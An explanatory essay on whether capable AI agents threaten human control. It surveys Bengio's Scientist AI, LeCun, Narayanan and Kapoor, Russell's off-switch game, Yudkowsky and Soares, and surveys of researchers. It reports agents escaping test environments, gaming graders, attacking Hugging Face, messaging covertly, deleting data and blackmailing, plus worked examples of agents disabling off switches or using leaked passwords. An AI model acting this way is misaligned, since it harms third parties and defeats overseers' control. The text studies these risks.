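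Evidence since ChatGPT only partly supports Gwern's claim that a tool can't improve itself and merely gives its best guess from a fixed set of data. GPT-4 got most of its abilities from predicting a fixed body of text, so a system that makes such guesses can be very capable. Reinforcement learning then produced much of the later progress in programming and mathematics, which supports Gwern. It also fits his essay's remark that this kind of training is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. But a model can learn mathematics by trial and error without acting on anything outside its computer, so this progress does not show that intelligence requires a wide range of possible actions.

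Training an AI to be more effective may still make it goal-directed. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that engineers can't get docile tools simply by wanting them, because this training tends to make AIs more driven. Their examples include OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. The experiments in which later versions of o3 sided more with their grader suggest the same tendency. All of this evidence comes from models trained with reinforcement learning, which Bengio wants to do without.

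Bengio expects his system to be more capable than today's. In the April 2026 interview, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he gave two reasons. The system would have to break its reasoning into statements that support one another, and it would learn cause and effect, which should help it in unfamiliar situations. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would surely be investing in the method if it worked better. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics and that the companies were too absorbed in competing to look at another method. He has since published the mathematics, so only his point about competition still applies. The disagreement can't be settled until someone trains such a system.

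Wiblin also worried that Bengio's proposed AI would be impractical, like the models of a year or two earlier that knew a great deal but struggled to use a web page. Bengio would train it on records of what other agents did and what happened next. Gwern's example of a robot arm suggests how this could fail: a record of random arm movements would contain almost no successful grips, so there would be little to learn from. People and existing agents can supply successful records for most ordinary tasks, but the method would be weakest at tasks nobody has managed yet. It would also depend partly on the agents whose training Bengio objects to.

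### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford, doubted that the future belonged to general agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he expected companies to automate work with many specialised services, including services for developing other services. One might design a circuit and another test it. Each service could act, but only on a bounded task, and would stop when it was done. Together, the services could do anything a superintelligent agent could. Drexler thought these narrow systems would outcompete general agents economically, despite the advantages of agency. In a later post, quoted in the online comment *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he made clear that he did not mean to dismiss concerns about agents.

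Companies do run agents somewhat like this. A coding agent usually gets one job, and its run ends when the job does. But most of these runs use the same general model, whereas Drexler expected specialists. The boundaries between agents can also fail. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had separate tasks on separate computers, but they still pooled their efforts. Copies of one model are probably easier to unite than a circuit-design program and a translation program would be.

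### Turning honest answers into an agent

Bengio and colleagues think that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent without even meaning to. Suppose that someone wants a table for six tonight at a restaurant that is already full. A short program could use the predictor like this:

1. It asks a language model for a list of possible next actions.
2. It asks the predictor how likely each action is to lead to a table.
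3. It carries out the action with the highest probability.
4. It adds the result to its description of the situation and starts again, until there is a table.

| Possible action | Chance of getting a table |
|---|---|
| Join the waiting list | 20% |
| Phone every half hour to ask about cancellations | 35% |
| Delete another party's booking with a leaked staff password | 90% |

The program breaks into the booking system. All three estimates may be accurate, and the predictor doesn't have the goal of getting anyone a dinner reservation. The third step, a single line of ordinary code, makes the program goal-directed, and the fourth gives it the memory that the predictor lacks. Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate calculating from acting, but those who leave out the third step can also add it back.

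In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that a predictor is very unlikely to become an agent by accident. Even if he is right, that would not stop someone from writing the four steps deliberately. The 2025 paper also warns that asking an AI for plans could bring back instrumental goals even without a formal reward, because picking the plans most likely to succeed resembles maximising a reward.

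The predictor might even recommend that its owner turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a short online post, points out that the best plan for reaching a goal uses every available resource well, and the AI itself is one of the owner's most useful. The owner could refuse, but the advice would often be sound, because a program that phones the restaurant all evening will do better than a person who forgets to call.

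If conversion is this easy, better tools will also make for better agents. *llms as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that good planning models would speed the progress of agents that people will build anyway. According to the post, one possible conclusion is to speed up research on agents and slow down work on tools, so that agents arrive before the tools get too good. AutoGPT suggests that agents gained little from planning models in 2023, since GPT-4 could write a plan but was bad at carrying it out. Agents could gain much more from a system whose main skill was estimating the consequences of actions.

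### Bengio's own agent

Bengio's early proposal, in 2023, left all actions to people. Three years later he told Wiblin that he had overemphasized this when explaining the idea, and that the world was demanding agents. He now wants to build an agent from the honest predictor. It would work much like the restaurant program, but it would estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Deleting someone else's booking would then score close to zero and phoning would score highest, provided that the safety goal includes not harming the people who made that booking.

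An agent trained separately from the guardrail could learn to exploit its mistakes, and Bengio called a completely adversarial contest between them "hopeless". He would therefore train a single network to choose actions and judge harm together, so that the agent does not push into areas where the guardrail's judgments are uncertain. He believes this agent would have the same kind of guarantee as the predictor.

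The proof that Bengio and colleagues published three months later covers only the predictor. Any agency would be in separate code that people can inspect, and they leave the safety of agents built this way to future work. They also note that an agent would need a cautious action to fall back on when the guardrail blocks its first choice. So far, Bengio has described the guarantee for agents in an interview, but not in a form that others can check.

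His change of position was less sudden than it looks, because he had already told an audience in April 2025 that non-agentic AI might be a path towards building safe agents. The 2025 paper suggested that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its own guardrails, would be a good starting point for safer agents. It also said people might need a safe superintelligent agent to defend themselves against a rogue one.

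Bengio has narrowed his case against agents. He still objects to training them by imitation and reinforcement, which he thinks gives them goals that nobody chose, and he once showed a room of specialists a slide that read only "Reinforcement learning is evil". But he has given up some ground, because the new agent would combine intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. In 2025 he and his colleagues argued that an AI is dangerous only if it has all three, so that removing any one of them would prevent most loss of control.

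The argument about instrumental goals also applies to a program that acts on a predictor's estimates, because the argument doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Suppose the agent with the 100-day job faces a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off. An accurate predictor would estimate an 80% chance of finishing the job if the agent leaves the switch alone, and nearly 100% if it disables the switch. A program that picks the higher number will disable the switch unless the safety goal forbids it. Bengio and colleagues list interference with people's ability to shut a system down among the harms that a guardrail could block. But the designers would have to describe other harmful shortcuts just as well, which is the old problem of specifying goals. The predictor can account for several interpretations of a safety rule, but not for a concern that all of them leave out.

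Honesty also does little to answer Mitchell, who objects to the loss of human control regardless of what happens inside the system. Bengio himself accepts that someone could remove the guardrail or tell the AI to fend for itself, and he considers this just as dangerous as losing control by accident.

### Would it arrive in time?

Wiblin reports that critics expect Scientist AI to arrive too late to matter because the leading models are improving so fast and are so expensive to match. At the recent rate, the time horizon on checkable tasks grows about tenfold a year, so the agents that LawZero's first guardrail has to assess in 2027 may be very different from those of 2026.

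Bengio replied that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable to him. He said it would be irrational not to try, and foolish to put all the money into patching current systems with monitors that nobody trusts. This is a good reason to fund the work, but it doesn't address whether it will be finished in time.

Bengio's near-term plan is more of an answer. LawZero would first retrain an existing model as a guardrail. This would give up the mathematical guarantee, which requires training from scratch, but might gain some time. The group would also train small models from scratch, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and compare them with ordinary models of the same size and data. If they turned out more honest and no less capable, Bengio hopes companies or governments would pay the billions a full-sized version would cost. One obstacle so far is that most of the open models his team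 tested scored worse on standard benchmarks after a little extra training of any kind, probably because they had learned the tests too well. That makes it hard to tell whether the new training does any harm.

How soon a guardrail could be useful depends on how capable it has to be, and Bengio has not been consistent about this. He told Wiblin that it needs less computing power than an agent because it specialises in predicting harm. But he also said a clever agent could defeat a simpler monitor, and the 2025 paper says a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. If the paper is right, LawZero has to keep up with the leading companies even for its first product. Bengio agreed with Wiblin that a guardrail as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing cost.

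Many safety researchers would rather spend their time on the patches. Wiblin illustrated their reasoning with hypothetical numbers. If patches can cut the chance of disaster from 50% to 10%, they achieve four times as much as a perfect method that removes the last 10 points. Bengio answered that people should do both, since his approach would cost a fraction of what companies already spend. Wiblin's comparison also depends on the patches working that well. If they brought the risk down only to 40%, most of the benefit would come from finding a better method.

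Bengio thinks most companies would adopt a method that was both safe and competitive. A leading company that moved a fifth of its staff to an unproven method could fall behind its main rival, so Wiblin suggested that a company already behind might be more willing to take the risk. Bengio found this plausible, but would prefer that a group of governments fund the work.

A guardrail is easier to sell than a new kind of agent because companies can add it to the systems they already have, but it would have to compete with their own models. Wiblin said that Anthropic had chosen its Mythos model to monitor Mythos because it did the job better than the alternatives, although a company that doesn't trust a model has little reason to trust it to monitor itself. LawZero would offer a more independent monitor, but Anthropic's choice suggests that a company may put performance ahead of independence.

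## Which researchers reject the warning, and on what grounds?

The warning about capable agents combines several claims, and its critics reject different ones. Yann LeCun denies that a capable machine would want power. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor doubt that a machine's capability would give it much power. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender think such warnings mostly serve the companies that sell AI. Stuart Russell and many developers accept the danger but believe people can build agents that stay under control. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also accept the danger but consider Bengio's remedy too weak.

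### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

LeCun's best-known argument is that people compete for rank because they evolved in groups where rank brought food and mates, and machines have no such history. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence and the drive to dominate are separate traits that happen to occur together in people. Even in people the link is weak, since the most intelligent seldom hold the most power. If LeCun is right, making a system smarter makes it better at reaching its goals but doesn't change them.

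Bengio could accept the point about evolution, because his argument doesn't depend on an inherited drive. An agent with a long job to finish has a reason to avoid being switched off, whatever the job is. Russell made this argument to LeCun in a public Facebook exchange in 2019, with his example of a coffee-fetching robot. LeCun answered that only a foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without any terms to keep it safe. That is a stronger position than the one about evolution, because it shifts the dispute to how well people design machines. Philosophers' doubts about the power-seeking theorems give LeCun's answer some support, since the theorems don't cover carefully chosen goals.

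LeCun described such a design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). His agent has a world model, which predicts the outcome of a series of actions, and a cost module, which scores that outcome. Part of the cost module is fixed, so training can't alter it. The agent searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. In later talks, LeCun added fixed constraints that every plan must satisfy.

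Suppose a robot waiter can reach a table in 20 seconds by pushing past a customer, or in 30 by going around. If its designers add a 5-second penalty for a collision, it will still push, because 25 is less than 30. A fixed constraint against touching people rules out the shorter route however much time it saves. Today's language-model agents have no such built-in constraint. Their safety rules are either sentences in their instructions, which they may ignore or lose, or habits from training.

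However, a constraint in LeCun's design can only apply to what the world model predicts. The agent at PocketOS had wrongly identified its target as test data, so a rule against deleting customers' records would not have blocked its command. Deceiving a person is also much harder to define than touching one, and an agent that searches thousands of plans may find one that the definition doesn't cover. Bengio's planned agent has the same problem. The two designs are quite similar, since both separate predicting from choosing and let people inspect the choice. But the leading companies are building a different kind of agent, so even if LeCun's design is safe, theirs may not be.

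The incidents of July 2026 have not changed LeCun's mind. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he told Fortune he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and has "zero concerns" about rogue agents. He blamed the Hugging Face attack on "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the isolated computers meant to contain the agents, and said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked of them. He is right about the sandboxes, but his second claim doesn't fit the records. Nobody had asked the agents to attack another company, and some of them noted that this was outside their task.

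LeCun went further in Seoul on 12 October, calling an AI takeover science fiction. The Korean article *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (Park, 2026) reports that he thinks current AI isn't clever enough to control humanity and, outside mathematics and software, mostly reproduces what people already know. He also expects progress to come gradually in many fields, so that no superhuman system could appear suddenly. With proper safety standards, he said, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft.

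The exception for software is large, because breaking into computers and much of AI research are both software work. The comparison with aircraft depends on safety standards that AI developers do not yet have. LeCun also has a commercial interest in a different kind of AI through his new company, AMI Labs.

### Would a capable agent also be powerful?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously without becoming anything like a separate species. Their argument doesn't depend on any claim about machines' goals. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

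Their argument starts with how technologies spread. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations eventually change how they work. Better AI can speed up the first stages, but the last ones depend on people, laws and habits. Factory owners who replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. Productivity rose once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work, which took roughly 40 years.

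Gwern used similar reasoning to predict the opposite. He thought a slow human step gives companies a reason to remove the human, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to slow change. Who is right depends on whether anyone is free to remove the step. For example, a programmer can turn off permission requests with one setting, but a drug company can't skip clinical trials.

In the second part of their argument, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change the world. People today have much the same brains as people did 10,000 years ago, but far more power because of their tools, knowledge and institutions. A very capable agent would have only the power that people gave it or that it took. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to try agents on minor jobs before trusting them with important ones, so an agent that took its instructions absurdly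 literally would fail long before it ran anything important. They also list defences that work whatever an agent's goals are, such as giving it as few permissions as possible, monitoring it and installing automatic cut-offs.

Trying agents on minor jobs would catch a clumsy agent, but not one that behaves well because it believes someone is checking. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that better tests and monitoring can address. They may be right, but if those measures are needed, a good record on minor jobs is not enough by itself.

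The Hugging Face attack is evidence for both sides. The agents had no authority there, so an agent doesn't always need people to give it power. However, hundreds of them working together reached only limited data before Hugging Face locked them out. Getting into a company's servers is far easier than keeping access once people have noticed, and gaining lasting power over a society is harder still.

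The AI companies themselves are a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. They can use a new model on the day it finishes training, and they face few of the obstacles that slow down a hospital or a bank. If AI took over most AI research, capabilities could improve very quickly inside the companies even if the rest of the economy hardly changed. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said his framework holds unless the trend breaks, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. But he denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

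He is probably right about work, because employers would still have to buy the systems, reorganise jobs and decide who is liable for mistakes. The argument is weaker when applied to a loss of control, because an agent trying to escape from its developer would not need the wider economy to adopt it first. The exception is also not remote. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

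Since July, Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their central claim but given more attention to the exception. The title of Narayanan's October interview on The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), sums up the claim. On 10 November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a research organisation that will gather evidence on the prospects for self-improvement and on how AI spreads. They describe advanced AI as transformative but still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They consider alignment only one of many defences and think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to absorb shocks and recover.

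The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor's framework in *AI is not a normal technology*, arguing that the only real disagreement left is whether AI will be able to do everything people can do, including managing other AIs. The blogger overlooks the difference between being able to do a job and having permission to do it, but identifies a weak point in the framework. A company whose AI systems supervise each other has removed many of the slow human steps that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

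Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi go further than Narayanan and Kapoor. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they call it a scandal that a 1990s science-fiction dream of superintelligence still shapes the debate. They do not think AI will produce a bureaucracy that can do without people. Narayanan has also argued that companies could choose a different course. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), Unger and Narayanan write that AI can develop in several directions and that too much research aims at replacing workers rather than helping them. Narayanan's position here is close to that of Mitchell, who also wants systems that leave people in partial control.

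### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after a dispute with Google over the 2021 paper on language models, objects to the project of building a superintelligence and has little interest in whether one would seek power. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to a group of futurist ideologies that they connect with eugenics. They also make an engineering argument that does not depend on this history. Engineers normally decide what a product is for and then test whether it does that safely. A bridge has a maximum load, and a drug has a dose and a disease to treat. A system that is supposed to do everything has no such specification, so nobody can say which tests would be enough.

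Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, rejects the assumption that language models are on their way to becoming minds. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that people who promise that AI will save humanity and people who fear it will cause extinction share this assumption, and that both make AI companies' products seem more powerful than they are. They want people to pay attention to how companies use these products now, including how that use affects workers, artists and anyone subject to automated decisions.

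These critics reject Bengio's reasons more than his conclusion. If a general system can't be tested properly, a general agent with tools is worse, since its errors become actions. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks, which would rule out most of the agents that worry Bengio. Some critics object even to milder descriptions of AI. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, remarks on AI in education from 23 November, Watters (2026) refused to accept AI as "normal".

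Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer who taught at Berkeley for decades, also thinks the discussion does harm. Cerf (2026) interviewed him for *Michael I. Jordan on AI* after the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose warning about extinction spread widely in September. Jordan called superintelligence a science-fiction term. He doesn't mind people discussing it, but finds it "very, very harmful" as the dominant topic. He attributed the worry to naive young employees who have never built real products for real people, and denied that it was common among researchers.

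His description doesn't fit some of the most prominent people who are worried. John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and built much of the technology, both signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Schulman expects "unprecedented social and safety risks" from systems he thinks are very near. Neither their experience nor the youth of other signatories shows who is right.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about extinction distract people from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The result counts against the simplest version of the objection. It does not show whether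 such warnings draw money, talent or politicians' time away from other problems, which is the kind of distraction Gebru and Bender have in mind.

Some sceptics disagree about whether the warning helps AI companies. Bender and Hanna think talk of doom makes the products look more impressive, while LeCun told Fortune that it was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Such talk might impress investors while frightening customers. Neither effect would explain why Bengio and Hinton, who don't sell these products, give the same warning.

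The division between present and future harm has also become less clear. A break-in at a real company, or an agent that invents people to pressure a volunteer programmer, is a present harm even if it makes people more afraid of future ones. Better security, independent testing and legal liability would help with both, so the two groups have more reason to cooperate than they did in 2023.

### Russell's agent that asks first

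Russell thinks giving machines fixed goals is the basic mistake. In *Human Compatible*, he proposes machines that aim to satisfy people's preferences but start out uncertain what those are, and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine has a reason to let people stop it, because an attempt to stop it is evidence that it was about to do something they wouldn't like. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues worked out a simple mathematical version of this argument in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017).

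Suppose an agent is considering whether to book a non-refundable flight for its user. It thinks there is a 60% chance that she wants the flight, which would make the booking worth +10, and a 40% chance that she doesn't, which would make it worth −10. If it books the flight at once, it can expect

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent asks first, and the user knows what she wants, she will approve the booking when it is good and stop it when it is bad:

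0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Asking is worth 4 points more than acting because the user prevents the bad booking. The agent leaves its off switch alone because the switch helps it achieve its goal, so nobody has to reward it for obedience or punish it for disabling the switch.

This depends on the user being well informed. Let p be the agent's estimate of the chance that the action is good, and let e be the chance that the user decides wrongly in either direction. Acting is then worth 10(2p − 1), and asking is worth 10(p − e). Asking is better only if e is smaller than 1 − p, that is, if the user's chance of error is smaller than the agent's estimate of the chance that the action is bad.

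| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Ask a user who is never wrong | Ask a user who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

As the agent becomes more confident, it has less reason to ask. At 99% confidence, even a perfect user adds only 0.1 points, so a short delay could make asking not worth it. With a user who is wrong 10% of the time, the agent does better by ignoring her. She may want this if the agent's confidence is justified, but it is dangerous if the agent is confident and wrong. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that an agent of this kind may refuse to shut down if its programmers have made a mistake in its model of what people value. That is when they would most need to stop it.

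Inattentive supervisors also weaken the argument. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the user in the flight example stopped bad bookings at that rate and approved every good one, asking would be worth about 2.5 points instead of 6, barely more than acting at once. An agent that accounted for this would gain little by asking, unless it could make its questions easier to answer well.

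The example also depends on the agent wanting what the user wants. An agent trained to maximise a score will value her answer only if it helps with the score, and may find influencing the answer easier than earning an honest one. The user doesn't speak for everyone the action affects, either. Someone who wants a restaurant table might happily approve deleting a stranger's booking.

Russell's work shows that agency and human control are compatible in principle, but not how to give a language model the uncertainty about human preferences that he describes. The leading companies still train their agents largely by scoring their behavior.

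### Can developers correct agents step by step?

Many people who build agents also accept the danger, but think they can learn to manage it as they go. OpenAI described this approach in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). The company once imagined artificial general intelligence arriving at a single moment. It now expects a series of steadily more capable systems, and expects to learn from each one how to make the next one safe. Developers can't predict every failure, so they release a system while its mistakes are still minor, watch what happens and correct it.

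This has worked in some cases. Anthropic changed Claude's training after the blackmail experiments and automated its checks after finding how much people missed. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring after the Hugging Face attack. A ban on agents in 2023 would probably have delayed these discoveries, because they came from studying capable agents.

Learning from failures requires that people notice them, understand them and have time to act before the next system arrives. OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages for two months before the company understood what was happening. At the rate METR recently reported, the length of tasks that agents can complete grows by almost half in that time. A correction can also remove only the symptom, as happened when Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test.

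The approach doesn't protect against a failure that people can't undo. If each new generation of agents had a hypothetical 2% chance of causing such a failure, the chance over ten generations would be about 18%, however much developers learned from smaller mistakes along the way. The shorter the time between generations, the sooner the risks add up and the less time developers have to reduce them.

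Some developers now doubt they will have enough time. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports an essay in which Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control. Ball thinks a real loss of control is "entirely possible if we do not act". Sutskever, commenting on *Pacing the Frontier*, is more hopeful. He believes people can have the benefits and manage the risks, but only if they build a way to control the pace of AI development before they need it.

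Paul Christiano's growing alarm is a particular problem for the step-by-step case, because he has long argued that AI would probably advance gradually enough for people to learn from weaker systems. He also helped invent the training of AI on human feedback. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In November, Forbes Australia reported that he had told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

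Geoffrey Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than people expected and that nobody knows how to control it. Neither man offered a calculation that others could check, but Christiano's reason matches what Højmark and colleagues found in o3, whose later versions relied more on their beliefs about the grader. His three-year estimate also requires agents to become capable of taking control and to try to do so, and the study provides much less evidence about either.

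### Would avoiding agency be enough?

Yudkowsky and Soares share Bengio's fear of superintelligence but doubt that a system without agency would remove the danger. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe intelligence as predicting the world and steering it towards particular outcomes. They think anything that can solve very hard problems has to do some steering, even if it has no tools. To design a new drug, for example, a system has to choose which ideas to pursue, notice dead ends and find ways round obstacles. They therefore expect training for such work to make an AI more driven.

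If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, taking away an AI's tools would leave the most dangerous part in place. The AI could still act through the people who follow its advice, a problem Yudkowsky raised in his 2012 exchange about tool AI. They conclude that no one should build a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, whether or not its makers call it an agent.

Bengio would answer that the kind of steering matters. His Explainer chooses which ideas to consider, but its training doesn't reward it for changing what people do. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to such proposals that a training score doesn't determine what a system ends up wanting, as the coin game showed. Bengio's theorem addresses this possibility, but it doesn't establish how often training would produce a dangerous predictor by accident, so it can't settle their disagreement until someone can measure that.

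Yudkowsky and Soares are more certain than their evidence seems to allow. If the case for catastrophe needed five independent claims to be true, and each had a 90% chance, the chance that all five were true would be about 59%. They would object that their argument doesn't depend on every claim in a series being true. They think a superintelligence could go wrong in many ways and right in very few, so preventing one kind of disaster leaves the others possible. That would justify high confidence if they could show that safe outcomes are so rare. Evidence from today's models is mixed, since they often understand what people value, but some still cheat when a score depends on it.

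### What do most AI researchers think?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects famous researchers' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, including less than 0.01% for LeCun, 10–20% for Hinton, 20% for Bengio and more than 95% for Yudkowsky. The figures come from different years and don't all refer to the same event. The 46% listed for Christiano, for example, was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future in some way within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

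In surveys, many people answer identically worded questions, but the newest published results in the best-known series are three years old. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had published at six leading venues. They had invited about 20,000, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, so roughly one in seven took part. Grace repeated the survey in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, still listed the results as "coming soon". A November 2026 paper, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, still used the 2023 figures for comparison.

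Grace and colleagues gave different groups of respondents slightly different questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

| What respondents had to estimate | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that future AI advances cause it | 5% | 16.2% |
| The chance that they cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The chance that people's inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |

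Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the last figure should be no higher than the first. It is higher, perhaps because naming a cause makes the disaster easier to imagine. The medians and means also differ widely, so the mean is a poor guide to what a typical researcher thinks. A mean of about 16% could arise if 87 of every 100 people answered 5% and the other 13 answered 90%.

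Grace and colleagues found that most of the groups they compared had responded at similar rates. Such comparisons can't rule out that people interested in the risks were more willing to answer. In an extreme example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience of a talk at Harvard answered a version of the same question. Even before the talk, their average answer was 50.5%. The Harvard question also asked about AI development continuing "unimpeded", and capabilities had advanced since 2023, but people who choose to attend an event on extinction are not typical.

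Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that such vague ideas served as a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. Katja Grace replied that it was worth having at least one survey on whether researchers took the risk seriously.

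A larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), did not use probabilities. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers to take part in June and July 2024. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but they analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. About three-quarters worked at universities or research organisations.

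Only 3% of these researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. Another 4% named alignment and control. Most of the researchers (87%) thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a separate survey.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence. The answers don't fully support this, because people can have more than one worry. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name misuse as their main worry because it is happening now. The 2023 and 2024 results are therefore compatible, as many researchers consider a catastrophe possible but few rank it first. Existential risk, alignment and control also total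 up to 7%, about the same as jobs, though some answers may fall into more than one category.

Other surveys suggest that AI researchers have mixed feelings. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a study of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. They also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Many of the respondents answered before agents could do a full day's skilled work.

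Opinion seems to have shifted since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The question was about policy, and researchers could agree for quite different reasons, but the result is hard to reconcile with Jordan's view that only inexperienced employees are concerned.

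*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic who attended a safety meeting in October, offers one explanation for why academics and people in AI safety differ. After earlier generations promised too much and the field lost its reputation, academics learned to avoid predictions and stick to results they could demonstrate. The author considers this caution less relevant now that so many once-speculative abilities exist. Researchers struggle to name a specific task they are sure AI won't be able to do soon.

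The International AI Safety Report is the broadest attempt to describe the disagreement. Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and over 30 countries and international organisations support it. The first edition, in January 2025, found that some experts considered a loss of control implausible, others thought it likely, and a third group saw it as a modest risk that deserved attention because the consequences would be so severe. The second edition, in February 2026, also found experts divided. It concluded that systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for a serious loss of control, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Sceptics may doubt the report's balance because Bengio chairs it, though it includes their view as well as his. The second edition was published five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it could not take that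 into account.

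## What do the critics want done, and what speaks against it?

A law that banned only full autonomy could satisfy Mitchell without addressing Bengio's main worry, because companies could still train a superintelligence as long as people approved what it did. Bengio has signed an appeal for a ban on superintelligence, but that ban would not stop today's coding agents from deleting databases. The proposals made since 2024 range from rules for single products to an international treaty, and the broader ones depend more on cooperation between rivals.

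### Rules for agents that people already use

Mitchell and colleagues make the narrowest proposal, which is that nobody should develop agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits people have set. Companies could still sell agents that book flights or repair software within those limits. An inspector could check a commercial product by reading its scaffold and trying to make the agent exceed its permissions. Such inspections would not stop a programmer from building a prohibited agent at home, because a scaffold can be written in an afternoon.

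Lawmakers would also have to define an agent. The EU's AI Act describes an AI system as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", which covers nearly everything, and sets no general limit on the level. A definition based on the model would fail because the same model can run a chatbot and an agent. One based on whether software uses tools in a loop would include a harmless program that keeps checking train times. It may be easier to regulate specific actions. A law could require a person's confirmation before any software empties a bank account or deletes records that nobody can restore, whether or not the software counts as an agent. The requirement would have to be limited to a few kinds of decisions, since people who approve requests all day stop reading them.

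Other proposals limit what agents can reach or how far ahead they plan. Chan and colleagues suggested keeping highly agentic systems out of sectors such as energy and finance, and Cohen and colleagues discussed agents that care only about the near future. Limits on reach are fairly easy to check. For example, a hospital can show an auditor that its agent has no password for the drug storage.

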